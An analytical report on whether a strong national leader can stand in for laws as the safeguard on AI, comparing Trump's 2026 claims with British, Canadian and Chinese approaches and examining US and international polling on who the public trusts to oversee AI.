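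Vance's speech argued for deregulation, which resembles the strong-leader argument because both lead to few new laws, but the reasons differ. Deregulators think rules would do more harm than they prevent, which could be true even under a mediocre president. People who rely on a strong leader accept that AI needs restraining and say that the leader will do it.

Trump used both arguments on September 14, 2026, but they don't fit together well. If the safety fears are a hoax, AI needs no guardrail and the president's IQ is irrelevant. He could reconcile the arguments by saying that fears of extinction are false but companies still need to be watched for ordinary misconduct. His reference to "bad, or potentially bad" things may mean roughly that.

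Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the AI chipmaker Nvidia, told an AI summit in Washington on July 23, 2025, that "America's unique advantage that no country could possibly have is President Trump." The next day the White House quoted the line near the top of a press release, *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025). Huang was talking about an advantage over other countries, and he went on to credit Trump with seeing early how much AI and energy mattered. His remark resembles a strong-leader argument because it praises a person, but he didn't say that Trump would keep AI safe. Trump's own message to the summit, which the White House also published, was that America had started the AI race and was going to win it.

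Huang had good reason to be generous, because Nvidia needs the US government's permission to export its best chips. The week before the summit, Nvidia had announced that the government would let it resume selling one of them to China.

Others quoted in the release used similar language. Joel Kaplan of Meta said that Trump's "strong leadership on AI" would help the company "keep our foot on the gas". Kaplan valued strong leadership because it would speed the industry up, whereas Trump, in his post 14 months later, presented a strong president as what would hold it back. One president might do both, but Kaplan's praise is not evidence that Trump would restrain the industry. Americans for Prosperity, a group that campaigns for less regulation, praised the plan in the same release but asked Congress to codify it so that it wouldn't depend on the president.

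### Leading as convening

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said in June 2023 that he wanted the United Kingdom to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation". This was partly a boast about his country, but he also planned to bring other governments together. In a speech at the Royal Society in London on October 26, he argued that the public should not rely on AI companies "marking their own homework". He also said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

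A week later he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Several companies agreed to let governments test their models before release. Neither the declaration nor the companies' agreement was legally binding.

Sunak set up an AI Safety Institute, staffed by government scientists, to judge AI models, rather than asking people to rely on his own judgment. That weakens the possible criticism that he, like Trump, was offering a leader in place of a law, although he did put off legislation. The institute carried on after he lost office in July 2024, and the next government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Its weakness was that, without a law, it could test only what companies agreed to hand over.

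In the week of Trump's post, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the world could use a "technology stability" body like the Financial Stability Board, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). On September 22 his AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had discussed the idea with his counterparts in the G7 group of rich democracies. Solomon said the body would evaluate AI models before companies released them.

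### What a Financial Stability Board can and cannot do

Carney knows his model, the FSB, from having led it. He became its chairman in November 2011, as WatersTechnology's *Carney Reappointed FSB Chairman* records, and held the post until 2018. The G20, a group of the largest economies, created the board in 2009, after a financial crisis spread through banks whose national regulators had not been monitoring the whole system. According to the FSB (2026), the board brings together the authorities responsible for financial stability in 24 countries and jurisdictions, coordinates their work, and promotes effective regulation and supervision.

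The Financial Stability Board (FSB) can't give orders. Its charter creates no legal rights or obligations, and its members decide by consensus. They agree on a standard, each country puts it into its own law or regulations, and the board publishes reviews of which countries have done so. For example, the FSB publishes a yearly list of the banks whose failure would threaten the world economy. A bank on the list has to hold extra capital, but that requirement comes from its national regulator. The FSB can't fine the bank or send in inspectors, and a government that ignores the board risks only embarrassment and pressure from other members.

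The board's work on AI is similarly limited to requests and recommendations. On August 31, 2026, its chair, Andrew Bailey, asked governments to support "safe and responsible model release" as a priority. RegTech Analyst's *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions* describes 12 "sound practices" that the board has proposed for financial firms that use AI.

Solomon's version of a technology board would therefore do more than the FSB, which doesn't approve banks' products before they go on sale. A board that tested models would need access to them, and only a national law could require companies to grant it. The FSB can work through recommendations because its members already have regulators with legal powers over banks. The United States had no comparable regulator for frontier models in September 2026, and its review of new models was voluntary. So Carney's proposal depends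 on national laws of the kind Trump called unnecessary in his post.

It also depends on other governments, especially the US government, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American. On the day Solomon described the board, Carney and the leaders of 19 other countries issued a joint statement at the United Nations. They asked UN members to explore an international institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states" when AI passed certain levels of capability. Trump told the General Assembly the same day that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reports both statements, and also reports that Solomon suggested Canada was not taking a leading role in the effort.

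Two months later there was still no board. Carney met Xi Jinping on November 17 and the next day told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen that the lack of global AI governance was an "enormous risk" (Euronews, *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an 'enormous risk'*, 2026). The Canadian account of the meeting with Xi promised closer cooperation but named no organization or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026). By then Carney was suggesting smaller first steps, such as shared ways to monitor AI and learn from incidents. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had said in February that "we totally reject global governance of AI".

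Defenders of a strong leader can fairly cite this delay, since a president can call an AI company the same afternoon without waiting for others to convene. But the delay came largely from the US government's refusal to take part, so it is poor evidence that convening could not work with American support.

In October, Carney also promised to "play an active role" in setting the agenda of Canada's new AI advisory council, as BNN Bloomberg's *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role'* (2026) reported. Choosing which questions the experts discuss would give him a good deal of influence, and the council can't bind him. Even so, he was asking for advice from an outside body, and he never offered his own judgment as a reason to do without it.

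### "One vote" in China

Trump himself made the statement closest to his post, nine months earlier. He made his remark about China's "one vote" on December 11, 2025, while signing an executive order meant to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. He said of Xi, "He says do it, and that's the end of that." He also qualified his praise for the American system, saying, "We only have a system that's good if it's smart."

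Trump was complaining that a company might have to satisfy 50 states at once, and he envied the speed of a single decision by Xi. He didn't say that Xi's judgment kept Chinese AI safe. Atlanta Black Star collected reactions from critics who took the remarks as a confession that Trump wanted to be a dictator, but his words don't go that far. The order told his advisers to work with Congress on a national law, so at that point he still wanted a statute, though only one that would override the states.

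The December remarks share with the strong-leader argument the idea that one decision-maker is better than many. The September post added that the decision-maker's personal qualities make other controls unnecessary. The use of "smart" shifted in a similar way, from describing a system in December to describing a president in September.

### Does one-man rule mean fewer AI rules?

China has more binding national rules on AI than the United States, even though it is where one strong leader should be most able to take the place of such rules. By Trump's account, Xi only has to say "do it", and he has no term limit, opposition party or independent courts to constrain him.

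Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow measures issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and six other agencies. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must pass a government security review and register before launch. A rule that took effect in September 2025 requires labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Mills's *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (2026) reports that in 2026 the regulator penalized apps for labeling violations, including Jianying, a video editor, and Jimeng AI, an image and video generator. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) also reports tighter enforcement that year, along with new rules for particular sectors.

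China's Supreme People's Court also issued 24 articles of guidance on September 7, 2026, a week before Trump's post. They cover who is liable when AI causes harm, for example through a deepfake, a cloned voice or a claim that a chatbot made up. Mills (2026), in *AI Regulation China Sets 24 Civil Liability Rules*, notes that the guidance applies existing laws such as the Civil Code. China has no comprehensive AI law, though China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) reported in July that China intended to speed up legislation.

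Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, whose ministry runs China's foreign intelligence and secret police, wanted still more oversight. In an article published just before Trump's post in a magazine of China's internet regulator, he called for stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, and faster work on laws covering AI research, development and use. His reason, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), was that AI is outpacing existing laws, ethical standards and governance. The case for a strong leader starts from almost the same premise, that AI changes faster than legislatures act, but Chen concluded that China should legislate faster.

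He did not present this as an alternative to Xi's leadership. The article opens with Xi's instructions, which officials "must thoroughly study and understand" (translated in Cowhig, 2026, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*). One instruction is to "improve systems and mechanisms for AI regulation". So Xi does say "do it", but he is telling officials to build a regulatory system. The reason is probably practical. No leader can inspect all of China's hundreds of public AI services, so Xi needs officials to do it and written standards for them to apply.

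A defender of the strong-leader argument could reply, largely correctly, that Xi is the real control because he can change or waive any of these rules. But a leader with far more power than any American president has still found rules useful, so the reply doesn't support the claim that a strong leader makes them unnecessary. China is only a counterexample to the idea that strong personal rule and AI regulation are substitutes. One country can't show that autocracies in general regulate AI more than democracies do, and the European Union has a broad AI law without one-man rule.

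This evidence doesn't make China a model of AI safety. Much of its AI regulation protects the Communist Party. The 2023 measures require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and the first danger on Chen's list was the threat to "political security, institutional security, and ideological security", as Martin (2026) reported in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. A chatbot could pass a test of its political answers and still help someone write malicious software. The 2023 measures also exclude models that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they would not cover a dangerous system that a lab used only internally. The day after Chen's article, the internet regulator released a new framework that names "loss of control" as a core risk of AI, but Martin points out that the framework is guidance, not law.

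The rules also restrain companies and users, not China's top leaders. Chen warned about foreign hackers and spies, but Martin notes that Chen did not discuss China's own use of AI in cyberattacks. If Xi used AI against his opponents, no Chinese court could stop him and the legislature would not try. Institutional oversight has to bind whoever holds office, and by that standard China has very little oversight of its leader, despite its extensive AI regulation.

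## Did Americans trust the president on AI in the autumn of 2026?

Most Americans did not approve of how Trump was handling AI in the autumn of 2026. In three polls from the weeks after his September 14 post, between 52% and 56% disapproved and no more than a third approved. An American president who presents himself as the only guardrail on AI needs voters to believe him, because they choose who holds the office, whereas Xi Jinping can set China's AI rules whether or not the public believes in him. The ratings therefore count against the strong-leader argument, but they are weaker evidence than they look, because many people had no opinion of Trump's record on AI and no published poll seems to have included a question about his claim to be the only guardrail.

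### The ratings, and who collected them

UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), published on the same day as the post, reports that 57% of Americans thought Trump had handled AI poorly, while 23% thought he had handled it well. These widely quoted figures come from a University of Massachusetts Amherst poll of 1,000 respondents.

These numbers probably come from interviews on August 21–26, before the "strong and smart" post, though their date makes them easy to mistake for the public's response to it. UMass Poll's *Nearly All Americans Believe There is Corruption in the Federal Government* (2026), released 12 days earlier, gives those interview dates and has the same number of respondents. *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism* (Zapler, 2026) presents the 57% alongside the post as an example of Trump defying voters. That is fair, since people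 already held the opinion, but the figure can't be evidence of how they reacted to the post. A White House spokesperson told Zapler that Trump's instincts put American workers, businesses and communities first, and mentioned investment, the border and crime but not AI.

The news outlet Puck asked 1,004 likely voters about AI on July 9–13. In its *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 30% approved of Trump's handling of AI, 47% disapproved and 22% were unsure. Puck used the usual wording of American polls, as did YouGov's daily question from September 15, *Do you approve or disapprove of the way Donald Trump is handling* (2026), which ends with "artificial intelligence".

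*Trump and AI* (2026), a one-page document, reports the survey taken soonest after the post. The pollster questioned 1,007 likely voters online on September 15 and 16 and reported a margin of error of 4 points. Of these voters, 19% approved of Trump's handling of "AI policy", 52% disapproved and 29% were not sure.

The document doesn't name the survey's pollster or sponsor. Its layout resembles that of a June survey from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI, 2026), and its description of the sample is nearly the same as the one in *AI Principles* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Both groups campaign for stricter rules on AI. The same firm may have done the fieldwork for all three surveys, but that wouldn't show who paid for this one.

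An unsigned survey deserves some suspicion, because a sponsor could run several and release only the one it liked. But this survey's sample doesn't look unusually hostile to Trump. His overall job approval in it was 37%, close to the 38% that Puck found in July.

Navigator Research, a progressive polling group, did its interviews on October 1–5, just after Trump and the AI executives had signed the Accord. Its report, *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), gives 33% approval and 52% disapproval. That approval figure is the highest of the five, although one might expect a progressive group to find worse numbers for a Republican president.

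The latest rating is from a November Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters. EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence*, citing The Independent, reports that 26% approved and 56% disapproved.

| Poll (2026) | Respondents | Approve or "well" | Disapprove or "poorly" | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puck, July 9–13 | Likely voters | 30% | 47% | 22% |
| UMass Poll, probably August 21–26 | Adults | 23% | 57% | 20% |
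| *Trump and AI*, September 15–16 | Likely voters | 19% | 52% | 29% |
| Navigator Research, October 1–5 | Americans | 33% | 52% | 15% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, November, in EconoTimes | Registered voters | 26% | 56% | 18% |

The share who were unsure, shown in the last column, is large for a question about a president. In Puck's survey, 22% were unsure about Trump's handling of AI, the same share as were unsure whether he should have asked FIFA to review an American soccer player's red card. Only 1% were unsure about his job performance overall, and 3% each about his handling of the economy, immigration and foreign policy.

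A low approval rating can therefore reflect indecision as well as disapproval. Early that summer, YouGov's *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more* put approval of Trump's handling of Iran at 29%, about the same as Puck's figure for AI. But 64% disapproved of his handling of Iran, compared with 47% on AI, where a sizable group was undecided.

### Why Republican approval was so much lower on AI

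The unidentified September survey is the most useful of the five here because it breaks down both Trump's job approval and his rating on AI by party. The same people answered both questions, so differences between pollsters can't explain the gap between the two ratings.

| | Job as president: approve / disapprove / not sure | AI policy: approve / disapprove / not sure |
|---|---|---|
| All likely voters | 37 / 61 / 2 | 19 / 52 / 29 |
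| Democrats | 4 / 95 / 2 | 4 / 86 / 10 |
| Independents | 32 / 63 / 6 | 15 / 50 / 36 |
| Republicans | 77 / 23 / 0 | 40 / 18 / 42 |

Republican approval of Trump drops from 77% to 40% when the subject is AI, but the drop reflects uncertainty rather than opposition. Disapproval also falls, from 23% to 18%, and the "not sure" share rises from 0% to 42%, which accounts for both declines.

These are net figures, so they could hide some movement in both directions. A few Republicans who like Trump's presidency may dislike his AI policy, while others who dislike his presidency may be unsure about AI. But even if all of the 40% who approved of him on AI and the 18% who disapproved also approved of his job performance, they would account for only 58 of the 77 points of Republican job approval. At least 19% of Republicans therefore approved of his presidency and were unsure about his AI policy. The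 true figure is probably well above 19%, because a figure that low would require that no Republican critic of Trump disapproved of him on AI.

The sample of Republicans is also smaller than the full sample. The document doesn't give their number, but if there were about 400, their margin of error would be around 6 points. The fall in disapproval could therefore be due to chance, but a jump from 0% to 42% would be too large for that.

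Among Republicans with an opinion, 69% approved of Trump on AI, modestly below the 77% who approved of his job performance overall. Among all independents, approval was 17 points lower on AI than overall and disapproval was 13 points lower, so most of the difference is again uncertainty. But among independents with an opinion, approval was also lower on AI, at about 23% compared with 34% overall. Trump seems to have had a real weakness on AI with independents, in addition to the large share who didn't know.

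Among Democrats, approval was 4% on both questions, and only 10% were unsure about AI. They are unlikely to have read that much more about AI policy than Republicans had, so they probably fell back on their opinion of the president, as people often do when they know little about a subject.

Many Republicans could have done the same in Trump's favor but didn't. This matters because the strong-leader argument relies on people moving from confidence in the leader to confidence in how he will handle AI. The day after Trump told the country it had a strong and smart president "in spades", a large share of Republicans approved of him but did not say they approved of his AI policy.

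Why they held back is less clear. The simplest explanation is that they hadn't followed the subject, since only 2% of voters in Puck's July survey named AI as the country's biggest issue. Or they may have been confused by Trump's shift from a possible guardrail on Sunday to none on Monday. Loyal Republicans may also have answered "not sure" to avoid criticizing him. The survey can't show which explanation is right, but the difference matters because voters who hadn't followed the subject might still come to trust Trump on it, unlike those who had already decided but didn't want to criticize him.

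### Did the post change his ratings?

The ratings from before and after September 14 are about the same. Approval averages 26.5% in the two earlier polls and 26% in the three later ones. Disapproval averages 52% in the earlier polls and 53% in the later ones. Averages of polls this different are weak evidence, but they give no sign of a large shift either way.

The polls also differ too much to reveal a small shift. Approval after the post ranges from 19% to 33% in surveys taken less than three weeks apart. Some of that gap is probably due to wording, since "AI policy" may sound more technical than "AI" and lead more people to say they aren't sure. Pollsters also interview different groups and differ in how openly they offer "not sure" as an answer. Comparing one pollster's result with another's would therefore mostly measure differences between the pollsters. Comparing UMass's 23% with Navigator's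 33% would suggest that the post raised Trump's approval by 10 points, while comparing Puck's 30% with the unidentified survey's 19% would suggest that the post lowered it by 11.

UMass polls from before the post allow a fairer comparison because they asked the same question each time. The share who said Trump had handled AI poorly rose from 50% in March to 57%, and the share who chose the harshest answer, "not well at all", rose from 36% to 43%. UMass Poll's *Trump Approval, Views on Epstein & Iran* (2026) gives a margin of error of 3.5 points for the March survey. If the later survey had a similar margin, the margin on the difference is about 5 points, so a rise of 7 is probably real. Opinion was therefore turning against Trump on AI months before he wrote the post. If a poll in October had found a further rise, the most likely explanation would have been that the trend had continued.

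His overall ratings were also slipping. Job approval among likely voters was 45% in FLI's February survey and 40% in AIPI's June survey, compared with the 37% in the unidentified September survey. If the same firm ran all three, his approval fell 8 points in seven months. By late November, YouGov's *Trump's net approval hits a new low* (2026) described a long downward trend among registered voters. Unpopular presidents tend to get lower ratings on every issue, so Trump's rating on AI might have fallen even if he had never mentioned the subject.

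Not every measure changed. The AP-NORC Center (2026), a joint polling project of the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, found that 26% of adults in late July, and again on September 24–28, thought the country was heading in the right direction. The post didn't visibly change the national mood.

Even perfect polls on September 11 and September 15 would not have isolated the effect of the post. Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay, the support from rival companies and Trump's remarks in Ireland all came within about a week. Any change between the two polls would have reflected people's reactions to all of these events, including AI executives' statements that AI was moving too fast. A White House summit and the Accord also came before Navigator's October poll.

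Many people may not have noticed the post. Navigator found that 59% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the summit and the executive order that officially renamed AI "Super Intelligence", even though those were large public events with the heads of several famous companies. A Truth Social post could easily have reached fewer people, although its wording was more memorable and the press quoted it for weeks.

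One poll result did move in the direction Trump would have wanted. Navigator reported that Republicans' view of AI went from 47% favorable and 48% unfavorable in September to 54% and 39% in early October. This looks more like a return to normal than a change of mind, since the figures were 55% and 38% in December 2025, though some Republicans may have followed Trump when he defended the industry. The result is also about AI, and a person can like chatbots without thinking that a president can control the companies.

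### What approval leaves out

Issue approval measures how people rate a leader's record on a subject, whereas Trump asked people in his post to accept a claim and a promise. Approval and trust overlap, since few people would rely on a leader whose record they dislike, but a person can approve of a leader's record and still doubt what he says, or the reverse.

The unidentified survey asked whether Trump puts innovation or safety first in AI. Among Republicans, 28% said safety, 42% said innovation and 30% were not sure. Since 40% of Republicans approved of his AI policy, at least 12% of Republicans, or three in ten of those who approved, must have done so without saying that he puts safety first. Some of them may have approved because they wanted him to help the industry, like the executives who praised his "strong leadership" in 2025. Approval for that reason doesn't count as trust in him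 to guard against AI's risks.

Disapproval is also ambiguous, because a voter might give Trump poor marks on AI over a nearby data center. In the UMass survey, 65% of Americans opposed having one built in their community, and Trump had written in late August that places which refused them would end up "backwards and poor". When UMass asked people to explain their view of data centers, 28% of the answers concerned the environment or natural resources, 15% land use and local disruption, and 10% utility bills, while 13% mentioned general distrust of AI and the industry. Jesse Rhodes, a co-director of the poll, warned against treating opposition to data centers as a stand-in for fear of AI. The same caution applies to the president's rating, because someone angry about an electricity bill may still believe that Trump would stop a dangerous model.

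Some people may also have disapproved because they thought Trump was doing too much. A libertarian might have disliked the June executive order, and an investor might have disliked his quarrel with Anthropic. Other polls suggest that such people were a minority. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86% support for independent safety standards for AI companies, which would be unlikely if most of the public thought the government was too strict.

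Questions about priorities are a closer measure of trust than approval ratings. In the unidentified survey, 76% of likely voters said that safety was their own priority in AI, and 13% thought it was Trump's. Safety was the priority for 73% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats. Many Republicans who prioritized safety therefore did not say that Trump did too. In November, CNN's data analyst Harry Enten similarly said that voters did not believe the administration had the right priorities on AI.

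This damages the strong-leader argument more than the approval ratings do. People can be unsure about a president's record and still expect him to act in a crisis, but they have less reason to rely on him as a guardrail if they think he cares more about speed than safety. However, the question forces a choice, so a respondent who says Trump puts innovation first could also think that he puts safety a close second and that this is good enough. The 32% who were not sure of his priority should not be counted as believing that he puts innovation ahead of safety.

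In an October Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), most voters said that neither Trump's administration nor Congress was taking the risks of AI seriously enough. Trump had called the safety fears a hoax three weeks earlier, though taking risks seriously was part of what he was asking people to trust him to do. A defender of strong leaders can rightly point out that Congress did badly too, so distrust of the president doesn't automatically mean confidence in lawmakers. Most voters in the poll still wanted the government to write new regulations.

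The August UMass survey found that 53% of Americans considered the presidency the most corrupt institution in the federal government. The question was not specifically about AI, and opinions split along party lines. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that people who had no view of Trump's AI policy would take his word that he had stopped AI "people" from doing bad things.

### The question pollsters would need to ask

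The closest thing to a test of Trump's claim is a survey question asked four months before he made it. In May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that favors AI safeguards, surveyed 750 Republican voters. ARI told them that Trump had called, on Fox News, for some safeguards to stop uncontrolled AI agents from undermining the financial system or the economy, and asked whether they agreed (ARI 2026). Sixty-three percent agreed strongly, 26% agreed somewhat, and 6% were not sure. About three-quarters also supported letting the government test advanced systems before release, a plan the White House said Trump was considering.

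Republicans therefore did have opinions about AI safeguards. They had trouble grading Trump's record in September, but in May nearly all of them could respond to a concrete proposal with his name on it. Nobody can tell whether those who agreed were agreeing with the safeguards or with Trump. In September he said something close to the opposite of that proposal, and a Republican who had agreed in May would have had to choose between the safeguards and Trump.

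A better survey would measure support for the claim separately from support for Trump. The pollster would randomly split the respondents and ask one half a question that doesn't name him: "Which comes closer to your view: AI needs no control beyond a strong and smart president, AI also needs laws that bind any president, or AI needs no special control at all?" The other half would get the same question after a sentence saying that Trump holds the first view. Because the split is random, any sizable difference between the halves would be the effect of naming Trump. UMass's August survey gives reason to expect a difference, since it found that partisan loyalty changes how people judge identical behavior by a president.

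The third option separates people who reject "only a strong president" because they want more control than that from people who reject it because they want none. Offering full alternatives also avoids a well-known problem with agree-or-disagree questions, which is that some respondents agree with nearly anything that sounds reasonable. That tendency probably raised agreement with ARI's question a little.

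Pollsters would need separate follow-up questions on Trump's honesty, competence and willingness to act, because an approval question combines all three in one answer.

Such a survey would need to be larger than most of those above. With 1,000 respondents split into two halves, the margin of error on the difference between the halves is about 6 points. Among Republicans alone, with perhaps 200 in each half, it is about 10 points, so a pollster could miss a fairly large effect in the group most likely to respond to Trump's name. Doubling the sample would reduce those margins to about 4 and 7 points.

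The survey should also ask people whether a strong and smart president would still be enough if the next president came from the party they oppose. A Republican who says yes for Trump but no for a Democrat trusts Trump but doesn't accept the "strong leader" argument.

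## Whom do people trust to oversee AI, and how many want a strong leader?

Most Americans who doubt Trump on AI want it to develop more slowly and under firmer control, but they disagree about who should control it. In a Fox News poll, only 11% of voters chose the president to oversee AI. Many more people, between about a quarter and 37% depending on the survey, say a strong leader would be good for their country, but most of them probably don't support Trump's claim.

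### What the public wants done

An AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 2026, found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Among Democrats, 76% thought it was developing too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans. In February, seven months before Amodei published his essay, 63% of adults had told the Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*), so the essay can't have created this opinion.

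More Republicans, 66%, said AI was advancing too quickly in a poll that YouGov (2026) took around the start of June. The drop to 54% could mean that some had adopted Trump's view by late September, but it is weak evidence of that because the two pollsters use different samples and questions.

Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Just under half said the same about competing with China, which was Trump's main reason for not slowing down. People could rate both goals highly, so the poll doesn't show what they would give up for either one. Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development and rapid development that would keep the country ahead of rivals like China, and 8 in 10 preferred careful development.

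In a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, majorities across the political spectrum said the government had done too little about AI. Cousens, Smith and Russell (2025) wrote in *Views of AI and data centers* that increasing AI regulation is one of the few issues with similar levels of support in both parties.

### Which overseers Americans prefer

The December 2025 Fox News poll is the most direct comparison of possible overseers. A useful companion is Gallup (2026), which asked how much confidence people had in various institutions, without mentioning AI.

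| | Great deal or quite a lot of confidence (Gallup, June 2026) | Should oversee AI (Fox News, December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| The president or presidency | 27% | 11% |
| Congress | 9% | 24% |
| Technology companies | 20% (large ones) | 28% |
| State governments | – | 26% |

Three times as many people had high confidence in the presidency as in Congress, yet voters were twice as likely to want Congress to oversee AI. The polls were taken six months apart, and Gallup's covered all adults rather than only voters, but these differences are too small to explain the reversal. More likely, people can have a low opinion of Congress and still believe that making rules for an industry is its job.

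Gallup's survey also found about as much distrust of the presidency as of Congress, despite the presidency's lead. Fifty-five percent had very little or no confidence in the presidency, compared with 54% for Congress, and more people were in the middle on Congress. The Supreme Court matched the presidency's 27% confidence rating, but only 38% had very little or no confidence in it. Gallup asked about the Court in general, so the result doesn't show whether people would want judges to decide disputes about AI.

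The technology industry came first in the Fox News poll, but only 28% of voters chose it, which is weak support for letting it oversee itself. In Pew's February survey, 59% of adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* reports that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly has fallen. Some voters who chose the industry may have thought that it was the only option that understood the technology, or that nobody else should interfere.

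Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) measures net trust, the share of Americans who trust someone to use AI responsibly minus the share who don't. Americans gave themselves +16, AI companies −14, and the federal government a lower score than AI companies. These scores measure trust in using AI rather than overseeing it, but people who think the government would misuse AI may also doubt that it can supervise others.

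A quarter of voters preferred the states, in the same month that Trump signed his order against state AI laws.

In research with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, Gallup found that most people wanted independent experts to test AI, and most also wanted government regulation, shared rules among companies and cooperation with other countries. 58% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans wanted the US to work with a large group of allies, but only 19% of Republicans wanted it to work alone. Respondents didn't have to choose between testing, regulation, shared rules and cooperation, which partly explains why each was more popular than any overseer in the Fox News poll. They could want experts to do the testing and Congress to require it, which is close to what Anthropic asked for in September.

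Neither party has won much trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither could do a good job. A week later, Navigator Research found a larger Democratic lead, 32% to 23%, perhaps because it asked about "Trump and Republicans" together. Another 44% trusted neither side or were unsure, compared with 26% on jobs and the economy and 20% on immigration. This suggests that many Americans who normally trust one side more haven't picked one on AI.

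### Wanting rules from a government they doubt

In Pew's February survey, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In the Quinnipiac poll about a month later, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. If both polls describe the public accurately, between 53% and 67% of Americans support such standards and also doubt the government's ability to regulate AI. The minimum is 53% because the two shares add up to 153%, 53 points over 100%.

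People can want rules for AI without trusting those who would enforce them. Someone who thinks regulators are slow or too close to the industry can still prefer a flawed regulator to none, and may like the word "independent" in Quinnipiac's question because of that distrust.

Supporters of a strong leader might claim the doubters for their own side and argue that people who have given up on the bureaucracy want someone to take charge. But Pew asked about "the U.S. government", which the president leads, and the answers changed a great deal when the presidency changed hands:

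| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans and those who lean Republican | 70% | 61% |
| Democrats and those who lean Democratic | 54% | 74% |
| All adults | 62% | 67% |

Congress passed no major AI law in between that would explain why the parties moved in opposite directions. The most likely reason is that many people were judging the president, first Biden and then Trump. This gives the strong-leader argument some support, because it suggests that people think oversight depends on who is in charge. But it also means that a president's word reassures mainly his own party, and even with Trump in office, 61% of Republicans lacked confidence.

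Pew's international survey from the spring of 2025 found a lower level of distrust, with 47% of Americans distrusting their country to regulate AI. It asked about trust in the country, not confidence in the government, and counted "some" trust as trust, which made it easier for an answer to qualify. The lower figure therefore does not show that distrust jumped by 20 points in a year. Pew had already found 62% in 2024, when it asked about confidence in the government.

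### Trust in the US, the EU and China

For that survey, Pew interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January 8 and April 26, 2025, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* gives medians across 25 countries, so half the countries had a higher figure and half a lower one.

| Trusted to regulate AI effectively | Trust | Don't trust |
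|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55% | 32% |
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

China has many binding rules on AI but is the least trusted in the table, which is evidence against the idea that laws earn trust. Supporters of institutional oversight might still point to the European Union, which has a broad AI law and is trusted more than the United States, which has no such law.

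People's general opinion of the United States or the EU explains more of the pattern. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favorable view of the United States trusted it on AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavorable view. In Poland, the equivalent figures for the EU were 61% and 17%. Many respondents presumably knew little about the AI policy of either and answered according to how they felt about the United States or the EU overall.

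Americans were about as likely to trust the EU (43%) as their own country (44%) to oversee AI. This is surprising because US leaders describe European regulation as an example to avoid, though few Americans have probably followed the details of the EU's law.

Trust in one's own country to regulate AI ranged from 22% in Greece to 89% in India, and supporters of the governing party were usually more trusting. This was true in the US, where 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted their country to do so a few months into Trump's second term.

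### How many people want a strong leader

Pollsters asked about strong leaders long before AI was a political issue. The oldest series comes from the World Values Survey, an international research project that has asked the question since the 1990s. Respondents rate several political systems as very good, fairly good, fairly bad or very bad ways of governing their country. One of these systems has a strong leader who can disregard parliament and elections (*American Values, Democracy, and the 'Strong Leader' Problem*, 2016).

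Democracy Digest's *Rift in democratic attitudes opening up across the world* reports that more than two-fifths of respondents favored a strong leader in one recent wave of the survey. Another Democracy Digest article puts support at 52%, up from 38% in 2009. Worldwide totals depend heavily on which countries take part and how much each one counts, so a change in the sample may explain part of the rise.

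Pew's question describes a leader who can make decisions without interference from parliament or the courts, and doesn't mention elections. Pew Research Center's *Attitudes toward different types of government systems* (2024) reports a median of 26% in favor across 24 countries in 2023. Two-thirds of Indians and about half of Indonesians approved. In Canada and most of Europe, at least half of the public called it a very bad way to govern. Support was generally lower in richer countries. The United States was a partial exception, with at least a quarter in favor even though it had the highest income per person of the countries surveyed.

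In 15 of the 24 countries, people with less education were more likely to favor an unchecked leader, and in 11, people with lower incomes were. In 13 of the 18 countries where Pew measured ideology, people on the political right were less likely to call rule by such a leader a very bad system.

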